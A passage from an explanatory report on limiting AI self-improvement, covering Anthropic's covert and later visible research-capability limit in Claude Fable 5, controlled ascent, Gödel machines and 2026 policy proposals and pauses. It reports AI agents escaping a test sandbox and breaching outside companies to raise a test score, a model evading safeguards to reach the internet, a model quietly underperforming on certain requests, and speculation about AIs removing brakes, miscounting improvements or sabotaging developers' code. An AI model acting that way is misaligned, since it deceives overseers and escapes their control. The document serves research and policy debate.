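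Finally, restoring a missing skill takes far less training than producing it did originally. Removal could work well against customers who reach a model only through a company's website, because they usually can't retrain it as they like, but the company can. Any of these methods could therefore help a developer limit its own self-improvement loop, but none could stop a developer that changed its mind.

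A laboratory could learn more without much difficulty by training two models of the same size, one of them on data with no text about machine learning. It could then give both the same hundred papers to read and compare how much each could speed up a training run. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the gap widened or narrowed as models grew, which would give a first estimate of γ.

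### Blocking requests instead

A company can also leave the skill in the model but block customers from using it. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain kinds of request. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to the public.

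Fable 5's safeguards against hacking give some idea of how well one skill can be restricted separately from others. On a test of attacks against the Chrome browser's software, its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs about as well as that model at hacking tasks. Fable 5 still scored 80.0 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, compared with 80.3 for Mythos 5.

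The safeguards lowered scores more where the boundary was less clear. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, a safeguard interrupted 20.9 per cent of the attempts, and the score fell from 88.0 to 84.3. Anthropic published no separate result for Fable 5 on a third programming test, because the test's central task, rebuilding a program from its compiled version, is something the classifiers are meant to block. AI research overlaps with ordinary programming at least as much as hacking does, so a classifier for AI research faces the same difficulty.

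### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its launch post listed safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces the passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", Anthropic said it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing leading language models. Its examples were building pretraining systems, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips, and designing AI chips.

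With the other safeguards, Fable 5 told users that it was passing their request to a weaker model. Here it would answer the request itself, less well, and not tell them. Anthropic named three ways of doing this:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- using steering vectors, which are patterns added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- attaching a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose

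This made the model itself worse at part of AI research, though only while it answered certain requests. It is the closest thing to a real test of this section's question, but the passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers became. Anthropic disclosed in the system card's section on model welfare that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, which is one sign that the effect was hard to contain. The version it launched did not increase the apparent distress.

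Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. But few organisations build language models, and the limit could affect a large part of the work of those that do.

### The objections

Much of the anger was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it had for biology. His complaint is hard to answer because a researcher who gets a poor result needs to know whether the idea was bad or the assistant had been limited, and a hidden limit that worked perfectly would make it impossible to tell.

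Other critics objected to the limit itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their responses. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for leading-edge AI research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

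Neyshabur's worry goes further than the stated policy, which targeted large language models and their infrastructure. But a classifier has to infer a user's purpose from a few pages of code, and code for training a medical model can look much like code for training a chatbot.

Anthropic explained in the system card that it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict those who ignored the terms. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing leading models with Fable, even if some were competitive, and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake.

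### The change to a visible limit

Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests that the classifier flagged would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified every time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology and its explanation for having hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff".

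The explanation is plausible, and it means that being open about the limit had a drawback. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The estimate of 0.03 per cent was for the hidden limit and may not hold for the visible one.

The change also made the limit milder in one respect, because a flagged user now gets the full capability of Opus 4.8, a strong model. On Anthropic's training task, Opus 4.8 achieves a 33-fold speedup instead of a 70-fold one. How much this slows a rival in the long run depends on whether Anthropic upgrades the weaker model. If Anthropic replaces it with each new release, rivals stay about one generation behind, so their progress follows the same curve with a delay. If it stays the same while the best models improve, the gap keeps widening. In either case, a blocked developer can go to another company.

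### What remains in force

The limit remained in place after the controversy. In a passage dated September 2026, Anthropic's support page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, still listed a classifier for "frontier LLM development". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also lists it for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface can receive a refusal labelled "frontier_llm", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A later version of that document adds the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the models with refusal classifiers, but they may not have this one.

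Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those this classifier blocks. It justifies this partly by saying that false positives are rarest in these categories. If so, the classifier has become considerably more precise since June, but Anthropic gives no figures to support the claim.

Anthropic expects the classifier to leave the vast majority of AI development and research unaffected. Of the five ways for AI to improve AI, the classifier is aimed at training a successor and designing chips. Anthropic's examples don't include a customer asking Claude to rewrite a coding agent's harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

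### Whom did the limit bind?

The restriction applied to Anthropic's customers but not to its own research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers that Mythos 5 does not include Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering before the release. In one typical session, a researcher asked it to help steer another model in a new direction, and it read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. Anthropic judged that such help was speeding up its work meaningfully but fell well short of doubling the overall pace of progress.

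The company was open about this aim. In the system card's risk assessment, it lists the limit as a factor that makes other developers less likely to rely on Fable 5 for important AI research. Its decisions to pause some of its own work were a separate kind of measure. Howard therefore described the policy accurately, though his conclusion is open to dispute. Someone who trusts Anthropic's precautions more than its rivals' could still think the arrangement safer than giving everyone the same help.

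The limit can restrain an intelligence explosion only by reducing how much one company's gains help another. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each gain led to a further 0.6 in the same laboratory and 0.5 in the other, and their combined gains grew by 10 per cent a cycle. If restrictions cut the 0.5 to 0.3, the gains would shrink by 10 per cent a cycle. Blocking Claude's help would achieve only part of that reduction, since companies also learn from each other's papers and former employees. And if the 0.6 inside one laboratory rose above 1, its gains would keep growing even if it shared nothing.

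## Can a brake be built into the system itself?

Unlike Anthropic's limit, a brake built into the improving system would work no matter who used the system, at least until someone removed the brake. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early and unusually detailed design for one, which he called "controlled ascent".

### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky was planning a seed AI and wanted it to be "Friendly", meaning it would reliably act for people's benefit. He thought a sudden takeoff would depend on the system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much work the programmers have finished on its goals. If the takeoff seemed likely to come before that work was ready, he wanted the system to pause until the programmers caught up.

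His example is a primitive program resembling Lenat's Eurisko. In its fullest version, the brake works as follows:

1. A counter goes up by one whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic (a rule of thumb), successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. A normal day brings about 1,000 of these improvements.
2. Programmers who have looked at the system and found nothing wrong press a button to validate the improvements so far.
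3. If 10,000 improvements build up without validation, the program sends the programmers an alert.
4. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself but otherwise keeps running.
5. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The margin allows for automatic learning that continues after step 4.

The program checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Programmers who are watching can let it run at full speed by pressing the button repeatedly. If they all went on holiday for two weeks, a program working at its normal rate would set off only the early alert.

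This keeps people involved by limiting how far the program can get ahead of their last inspection. The limit depends on the size of each improvement. If each one raises capability by 0.001 per cent, 50,000 of them compound to a gain of 65 per cent, but at 0.01 per cent each, capability grows 148-fold. Yudkowsky knew that a simple count would miss a jump in quality, and that a system might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still recommended the counter for every self-improving program because it was so easy to write. No published system appears to have adopted it in this form.

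### Why would the system comply?

A primitive program would comply because the counter is part of its code and the program can't understand what the counter is for. A more advanced one might delete the counter, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. Yudkowsky therefore wanted advanced systems' own goals to give them a reason to slow down.

In his design, the AI values self-improvement only because it expects a better version of itself to be more Friendly. Its programmers also teach it that it can make mistakes and that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it unfriendly. While guidance keeps up, a further step of long-term growth might have a value of +1,000. After 50,000 unvalidated improvements the value drops to −100, and after 51,000 it drops to −10,000. Improvements the AI has already made keep their value, so it has no reason to undo them. An AI that understood the purpose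 of the rule could point out improvements that the counter had missed.

The brake relies on the AI's goals, but it is meant to give programmers time to finish those goals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can accept a request to slow down without fully understanding the reason. It only has to believe that it may be wrong and treat what the programmers tell it as evidence about what its goals should be. That seems easier than getting all of its goals right. But the AI he imagined had explicit goals that programmers could write and inspect, which a modern neural network doesn't have.

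He also thought that the programmers could justify only temporary pauses to the AI, and that even these would stop working once the AI could predict everything they might tell it. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

### Does the cost of proof slow a Gödel machine?

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) wanted to make self-improvement as effective as possible. But his machine can rewrite itself only after proving that the change is useful, which might slow self-improvement down.

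The machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what its makers know about the environment, and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E means the expected value. The search program tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

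u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The value of waiting already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so if the axioms are correct, the machine never makes a change when it would do better to wait. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the search program.

Finding a proof can be extremely expensive. The initial search gives more time to short proof-generating programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share. If the right program is L bits long and needs f steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes roughly f × 2^L steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, with f at 1,000, this gives:

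| Length of the proof-generating program | Approximate search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |

At the start, then, the difficulty of finding proofs could be a very powerful brake, but proofs need not stay so hard to find. The machine can speed up its own search program, and Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one part is worthwhile. It could also add useful theorems to its axioms, or spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. It might even delete the search program if it proved that this would bring more reward, though he expects this only in unusual cases. The difficulty of finding proofs can prevent runaway growth only if it keeps rising fast enough as the machine becomes more capable, and nothing in the design ensures that.

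The proof requirement permanently rules out some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. With weak axioms, it might never rewrite itself. The requirement helps prevent bad changes, but it doesn't limit how large a provable improvement can be or how soon the next may follow.

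In the 2006 version of his paper, Schmidhuber left open which extra axioms a practical machine would need. The self-improving programs that researchers have built, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests. Schmidhuber's own earlier method, the success-story algorithm, let a learner modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. The learner solved a complex task in an environment it could only partly observe. Developers who wanted a program that worked have done without proof, which is a bad sign for using proof as a brake.

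### Fixed motives

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe a system they built that learns within limits set by its designers. They mean three things by "bounded". The system has a mission, which includes constraints it must respect. It may never rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the part that manages its motivations. And it has limited computing power, memory, time and knowledge.

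Their prototype, called S1, starts with a small amount of code and builds many small models of cause and effect. It keeps the models that predict well and discards the rest. In one experiment, S1 watched two of its developers hold a simple interview in which one told the other where to put coloured blocks and balls. After about two and a half minutes, it could play either part without mistakes. In a harder version, the conversation was about recycling and used 100 words. S1 watched for about 20 hours, and Nivel and colleagues again report no mistakes.

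S1 shows that a system can learn a lot while its motivations stay fixed. But the experiments tested its conversation and gave it no reason to try to escape its limits. The program that runs its models also stays fixed, so much of what it does is ordinary learning. None of its limits caps the rate of improvement. The closest to a cap is the shortage of computing power, but Nivel and colleagues designed the system to explore more possibilities for learning whenever it has power to spare.

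### Doing without self-improvement

Yudkowsky later described a more cautious design, the "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent. Its makers would build it from algorithms they understood and rely on a very large computing cluster to make it capable. The agent would not modify itself much, and people would continuously monitor its workings and every problem it was trying to solve. He hoped it might solve protein folding, among other things.

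Narrow systems of this kind exist. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes, using a learning algorithm that people designed. Most language models also keep the same weights after release, although their makers understand the training algorithm far better than what the model has learned. Nobody has shown that a general agent can be this powerful and still be simple enough for people to monitor everything it does.

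Bostrom's "stunting" means deliberately limiting a system's abilities or the information it receives, for example by giving it less memory or a slower processor. Removing particular knowledge from a language model is a more precise form of the same idea. In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of his book, one participant reports Bostrom's warning that it is hard to find a level of stunting at which the AI is useful but can't improve itself recursively.

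Limiting the information a system receives has some theoretical support. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a result by Zenil that a language model training itself cannot improve without limit unless it keeps receiving a signal from outside or gains a way to build symbolic models. Cutting off that signal might therefore stop the self-improvement loop. But the results of running a program or an experiment are also outside signals, and a system that never received such results would be much less useful.

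### Would an AI hold back by itself?

Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that capable systems may not need a brake, because they would have the same reasons as people to avoid building a more capable AI. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a more capable one with a copy of that goal. If the goal counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the original will probably lose.

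Giving both systems a single shared score would not necessarily solve this. Training often produces a system that pursues something correlated with a high score rather than the score itself. The original might have come to value collecting steel, for example, while its successor finds that aluminium paperclips are cheaper. To prevent such a mismatch, the original would have to solve much the same alignment problem that people face, which is how to make sure a more capable system has the intended goals.

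According to Salib, what an AI does will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor, and aligning that successor. He expects it to recognise the danger first, because this takes only some of the understanding that deliberate self-improvement requires. He expects alignment to come last, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. If he is right, progress would level off at roughly the human level until people or the AI solved alignment.

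Critics reply that the AI could begin with low-risk changes, such as faster processors, more memory or a better search tool. These would make it more capable and give it experience of changing itself, which might let it prove that larger changes were safe. Salib answers that safe changes are less likely to transform what a system can do, and that even running faster can alter its priorities. A backup might not help either, because a new version whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old one.

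The critics have the stronger argument if the Jones model is roughly right, because growth in that model can accelerate without the AI researchers becoming any smarter. An AI could therefore make a lot of progress without having to trust a mind very different from its own. It might also accept a risky upgrade if its developers were about to replace it, because it would lose its goals by waiting.

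Salib observes that GPT-4 could already explain these dangers and apply them to one AI building another. Anthropic and OpenAI now use much more capable models to help build their successors. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because these models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, but it suggests that a model can understand the argument and still do the work. If a model did refuse, its developers would probably try to train the reluctance out of it.

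He also considers whether reluctant AIs might stop people from building better ones by adding bugs to developers' code or spoiling their data. That could slow an intelligence explosion, but only if developers had already lost control of their systems.

### Would the system remove the brake?

Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more ability, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to remove whatever limits it. This is a serious problem for a counter the system can edit, and for stunting when the system can get more memory or computing power elsewhere. S1's designers dealt with this by putting its motivations out of its reach, but S1 was not clever enough to test how well that would work against a determined effort to change them.

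The best reply is to make the brake part of what the system values. A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the current one. If that function heavily penalized unguided improvement, the machine would have good reason to keep the penalty. Yudkowsky's later stages of controlled ascent rest on the same idea. However, this approach would also preserve the designers' mistakes. If they left a loophole in the definition of "improvement", the machine would have no reason to close it.

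The objection matters much less for a narrow tool. A program that only predicts protein shapes makes no plans that a brake could obstruct. But its owners can still remove the brake, and a competitor can build a system without one. *Superintelligence 13* makes a similar point about stunting and related methods, which seem only to stall an AI until someone less careful builds another that overtakes it.

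### Can improvement go round the brake?

Most of these designs, like a ban on self-modification, still allow an AI to help build a different AI. The Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites its own software, but the program it uses for its task can act on the world without one. If those actions include writing software for another computer, the machine could help to build a better AI without a proof. S1's protected motivations would not automatically pass to a new system that it helped to design. A non-self-improving agent could also work on a successor, unless the people monitoring it noticed and objected.

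A designer could respond by counting every rise in any AI system's capability that results from the agent's work. A system that understood why it was supposed to slow down might apply the rule this way without being told to. A simple program would need a precise definition, which would be as hard to write as a law with the same scope. The reluctance Salib describes has the opposite strength and weakness. It is strongest toward independent successors, because they could have different goals, and hardly applies to a faster chip or a better calculator.

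### Who measures the improvement?

In Yudkowsky's example, the program that improves itself also counts its improvements. A more advanced system could combine a hundred changes and record them as one, or store useful discoveries where the counter doesn't track them. It could also undercount by accident, because there is no natural unit of improvement. Yampolskiy points out that a change usually makes a system better at some things and worse at others.

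Even an honestly reported count of improvements would take a lot of testing to check. Suppose that a new version of a chess program wins 51 per cent of its games against the old version, with no draws. We would need about 10,000 games to be fairly confident that the new version was better. Checking 1,000 improvements a day that carefully would take 10 million games. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) analyses self-improvement with an ideal score for judging each version, and leaves open what would happen if the score were biased, noisy or inconsistent.

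The Gödel machine has an advantage here, because checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. An outside computer could check each proof before allowing the rewrite, so nobody would have to rely on the machine to check its own proofs. But the proof would still depend on the axioms, and if they described the environment wrongly, a harmful change could pass the check.

Controlled ascent partly avoids the problem by having people inspect the system. But spending one minute on each of 50,000 changes would take one person more than a hundred eight-hour days. In practice, people would have to look at a small sample or rely on another AI to do most of the checking.

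Checking that a system has not changed is easier than measuring how fast it is improving. The operators of a non-self-improving agent could compare its code and weights with a copy stored on a separate computer. A perfect match would show that the agent had not modified itself, but the agent could still have been designing a successor.

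## What limits could developers and governments set?

An external limit does not need the system's cooperation, but someone has to choose what to restrict and be able to measure it. Ord's possible limits include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a speed limit on the capability gained each month, an enforced pause whenever systems reach certain levels, and a ban on some approaches to self-improvement. A law, an industry standard or a company policy could impose any of them.

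Ord gives several reasons for considering such limits. Self-improvement could speed up capabilities more than safety research or public debate. One misaligned system could corrupt every system after it. Larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company with a few months' lead could pull so far ahead that no rival would catch up.

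### What the proposals restrict

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the most specific speed limit so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for American law. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it to make later models more capable. Another would let the authorities halt the training or use of very capable models that do not meet safety standards, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

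Earlier proposals would set different limits. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which a ban on self-modification alone would miss. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published that October by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would cap the computing power used in training.

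Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that companies should add the risk of AI accelerating AI progress to their safety policies. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that a developer pause certain research whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers be told.

| What is restricted | Proposal | Quantity measured | Trigger | Enforcer |
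|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Ord's monthly speed limit | Score on an agreed scale | Gain above the limit | Government, industry or company |
| Generation time | Amodei's waiting period | Days since training ended | A new leading model | Regulator (Anthropic is trying 14 days by itself) |
| Computing power | Draft treaty of 2025 | Operations used in training | More than 10^24 operations | Governments |
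| Research without people | Beijing red line | Human approval and assistance | Copying or improvement without them | National regulators |
| Research without people | *A Narrow Path* | Whether AI improves AI at machine speed | Any such system | National regulators |
| Research speed | Davidson | How much AI accelerates AI progress | A level set in advance | The company |
| Training or release | Alaga and Schuett | Tests for dangerous capabilities | A failed set of tests | Developers, an auditor or the law |

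### How much would a waiting period slow the loop?

Amodei calls the wait a control rod for the automation loop, which fits Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. It is also the closest thing in current policy to a minimum for Ord's generation time. Regulators could extend the wait, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, published two days after the essay, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould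 and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

The earlier model of self-improvement points the same way. With γ at 1, β at 0.5 and a wait of w years, it becomes

dG/dt = k × G(t − w) × G^0.5

Here G(t − w) is the capability of the newest system that researchers may use. The difficulty of the remaining ideas still depends on the capability already reached. Suppose that AI does all the research and that G starts out tripling each year, so k is 1.1:

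| Waiting period | Time for a thousandfold gain | Singular growth? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | Yes, in month 22 |
| 14 days | 24 months | No |
| 60 days | 31 months | No |
| 90 days | 34 months | No |

Any fixed wait removes the singularity, as a minimum generation time does, but growth is still explosive. With the 60-day wait, G rises nearly fivefold during one 60-day period around the date in the table and about tenfold during the next. A regulator who wanted growth to stay slow would have to keep lengthening the wait, or also limit how much each new model could add. Amodei has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

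The wait also leaves gaps. It restricts new models, so an older model could keep rewriting its own harness every few hours. A company could try to describe a new model as a minor update. NTV reports that safety and alignment testing would get narrow exceptions. The boundary is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

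### Limiting gains, chips or automation

A monthly limit on capability gains would avoid some of these gaps because it would count gains from any source. But how strict it is depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of the combined effect of chips and algorithms adds about 4.5 points, so a limit of one point a month would still let that effect grow about sixfold a year.

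Computing power has a clear unit and inspectors can count chips, but a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, in five years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would today. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research. Capping computing power for experiments, rather than for training, might slow the loop more directly. That depends on whether extra researchers can replace missing experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

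Rules that keep people in the research process use a bottleneck that already exists. Anthropic has found that human code review now slows its work because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A rule that people must do at least a tenth of the work at their present pace would limit research to ten times its present speed. Requiring only human approval is weaker, since a person can approve a hundred changes without understanding any. The Beijing red line would require human assistance as well as approval, but it does not specify how much assistance.

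The United States could forbid full automation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests this as a possible next step for a government that has already blocked a model. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all its customers. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). In both cases the concern was what other people could do with the model, not how quickly it might help build the next one.

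### Slowing everything or only self-improvement

These limits affect general capability very differently. A waiting period applies to one use of a new model. Under the rule as Amodei describes it, a hospital could presumably start using the model at once, while the company's own researchers waited. Delaying training or capping training compute keeps the new abilities from both hospitals and AI researchers.

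Limits on release would not slow self-improvement, because they keep a model from the public but let its developer go on using it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 before its launch. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expects research to continue at its present pace but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would give society more time to prepare for each model. Amodei's first principle also covers work inside the company, by requiring a risk assessment before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

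Slowing only self-improvement should sacrifice less progress than slowing all AI development. Even if developers stopped using AI in their research, human researchers could continue at roughly the pace they kept before they had it. That pace was fast, and it would still bring better models for medicine, law and other work. The sacrifice grows as AI contributes more, because a company whose research has become five times as fast would have to give up four-fifths of its speed. A government that wants such a limit would therefore meet less resistance if it acted early.

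### What thresholds have the companies set?

The three leading American developers have written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies:

| Company | Document | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
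| OpenAI | The same, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | The same, automation | AI can fully automate any Google team working on better AI, at comparable cost |

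Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell well short of this doubling. The 2025 version of the company's policy also had a lower threshold, which was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work.

The companies' responses vary. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at the High level and a halt to further development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before using a model internally on a large scale, which matters because the self-improvement loop runs through internal use. Anthropic removed its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported. Each company decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold, and would lose time and money if they had.

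Most of these thresholds measure how fast research is going, but not whether each gain leads to a larger one. A laboratory whose research was only 1.4 times as fast as before could already have a self-sustaining loop, yet miss every threshold that requires a doubling. AI could also double the pace once, meeting those thresholds, and then add nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues' product of elasticities would be a more direct measure, but nobody can yet estimate it precisely enough to use as a legal limit.

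OpenAI's second test for the Critical level may also come too late. If progress had to run at five times the old speed for three months before the company was sure, it would have made fifteen months of ordinary progress by then. The first test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give an earlier warning. Davidson's proposal is most useful if companies act on much smaller accelerations, while they still have time to prepare.

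### The calls and pauses of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading models. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not offer to do so alone. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

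Several critics doubted that the offer was sincere. It came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the offer was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway.

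In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

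A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. That made it easier for people with different views to sign, but the letter committed no one to slowing down.

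In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress" among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company has said the pause set it back against competitors.

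Governments were less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, the Associated Press reported.

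On 30 November, Anthropic began an experimental 14-day wait before using a new leading model in capability research, and moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold. These would limit the level of capability rather than its speed, and would require a reliable way to measure abilities that no human has.

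Of these steps, only the 14-day wait specifically targeted a company's own use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic's safeguard in Fable 5 also targeted AI development, but it restricted customers, not the company. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and Anthropic's delay affected its whole next model. Neither company stopped releasing products. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

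Binding rules would have to come from Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. That could change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects little enthusiasm from the White House. Some members want to go much further than slowing AI development. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

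### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

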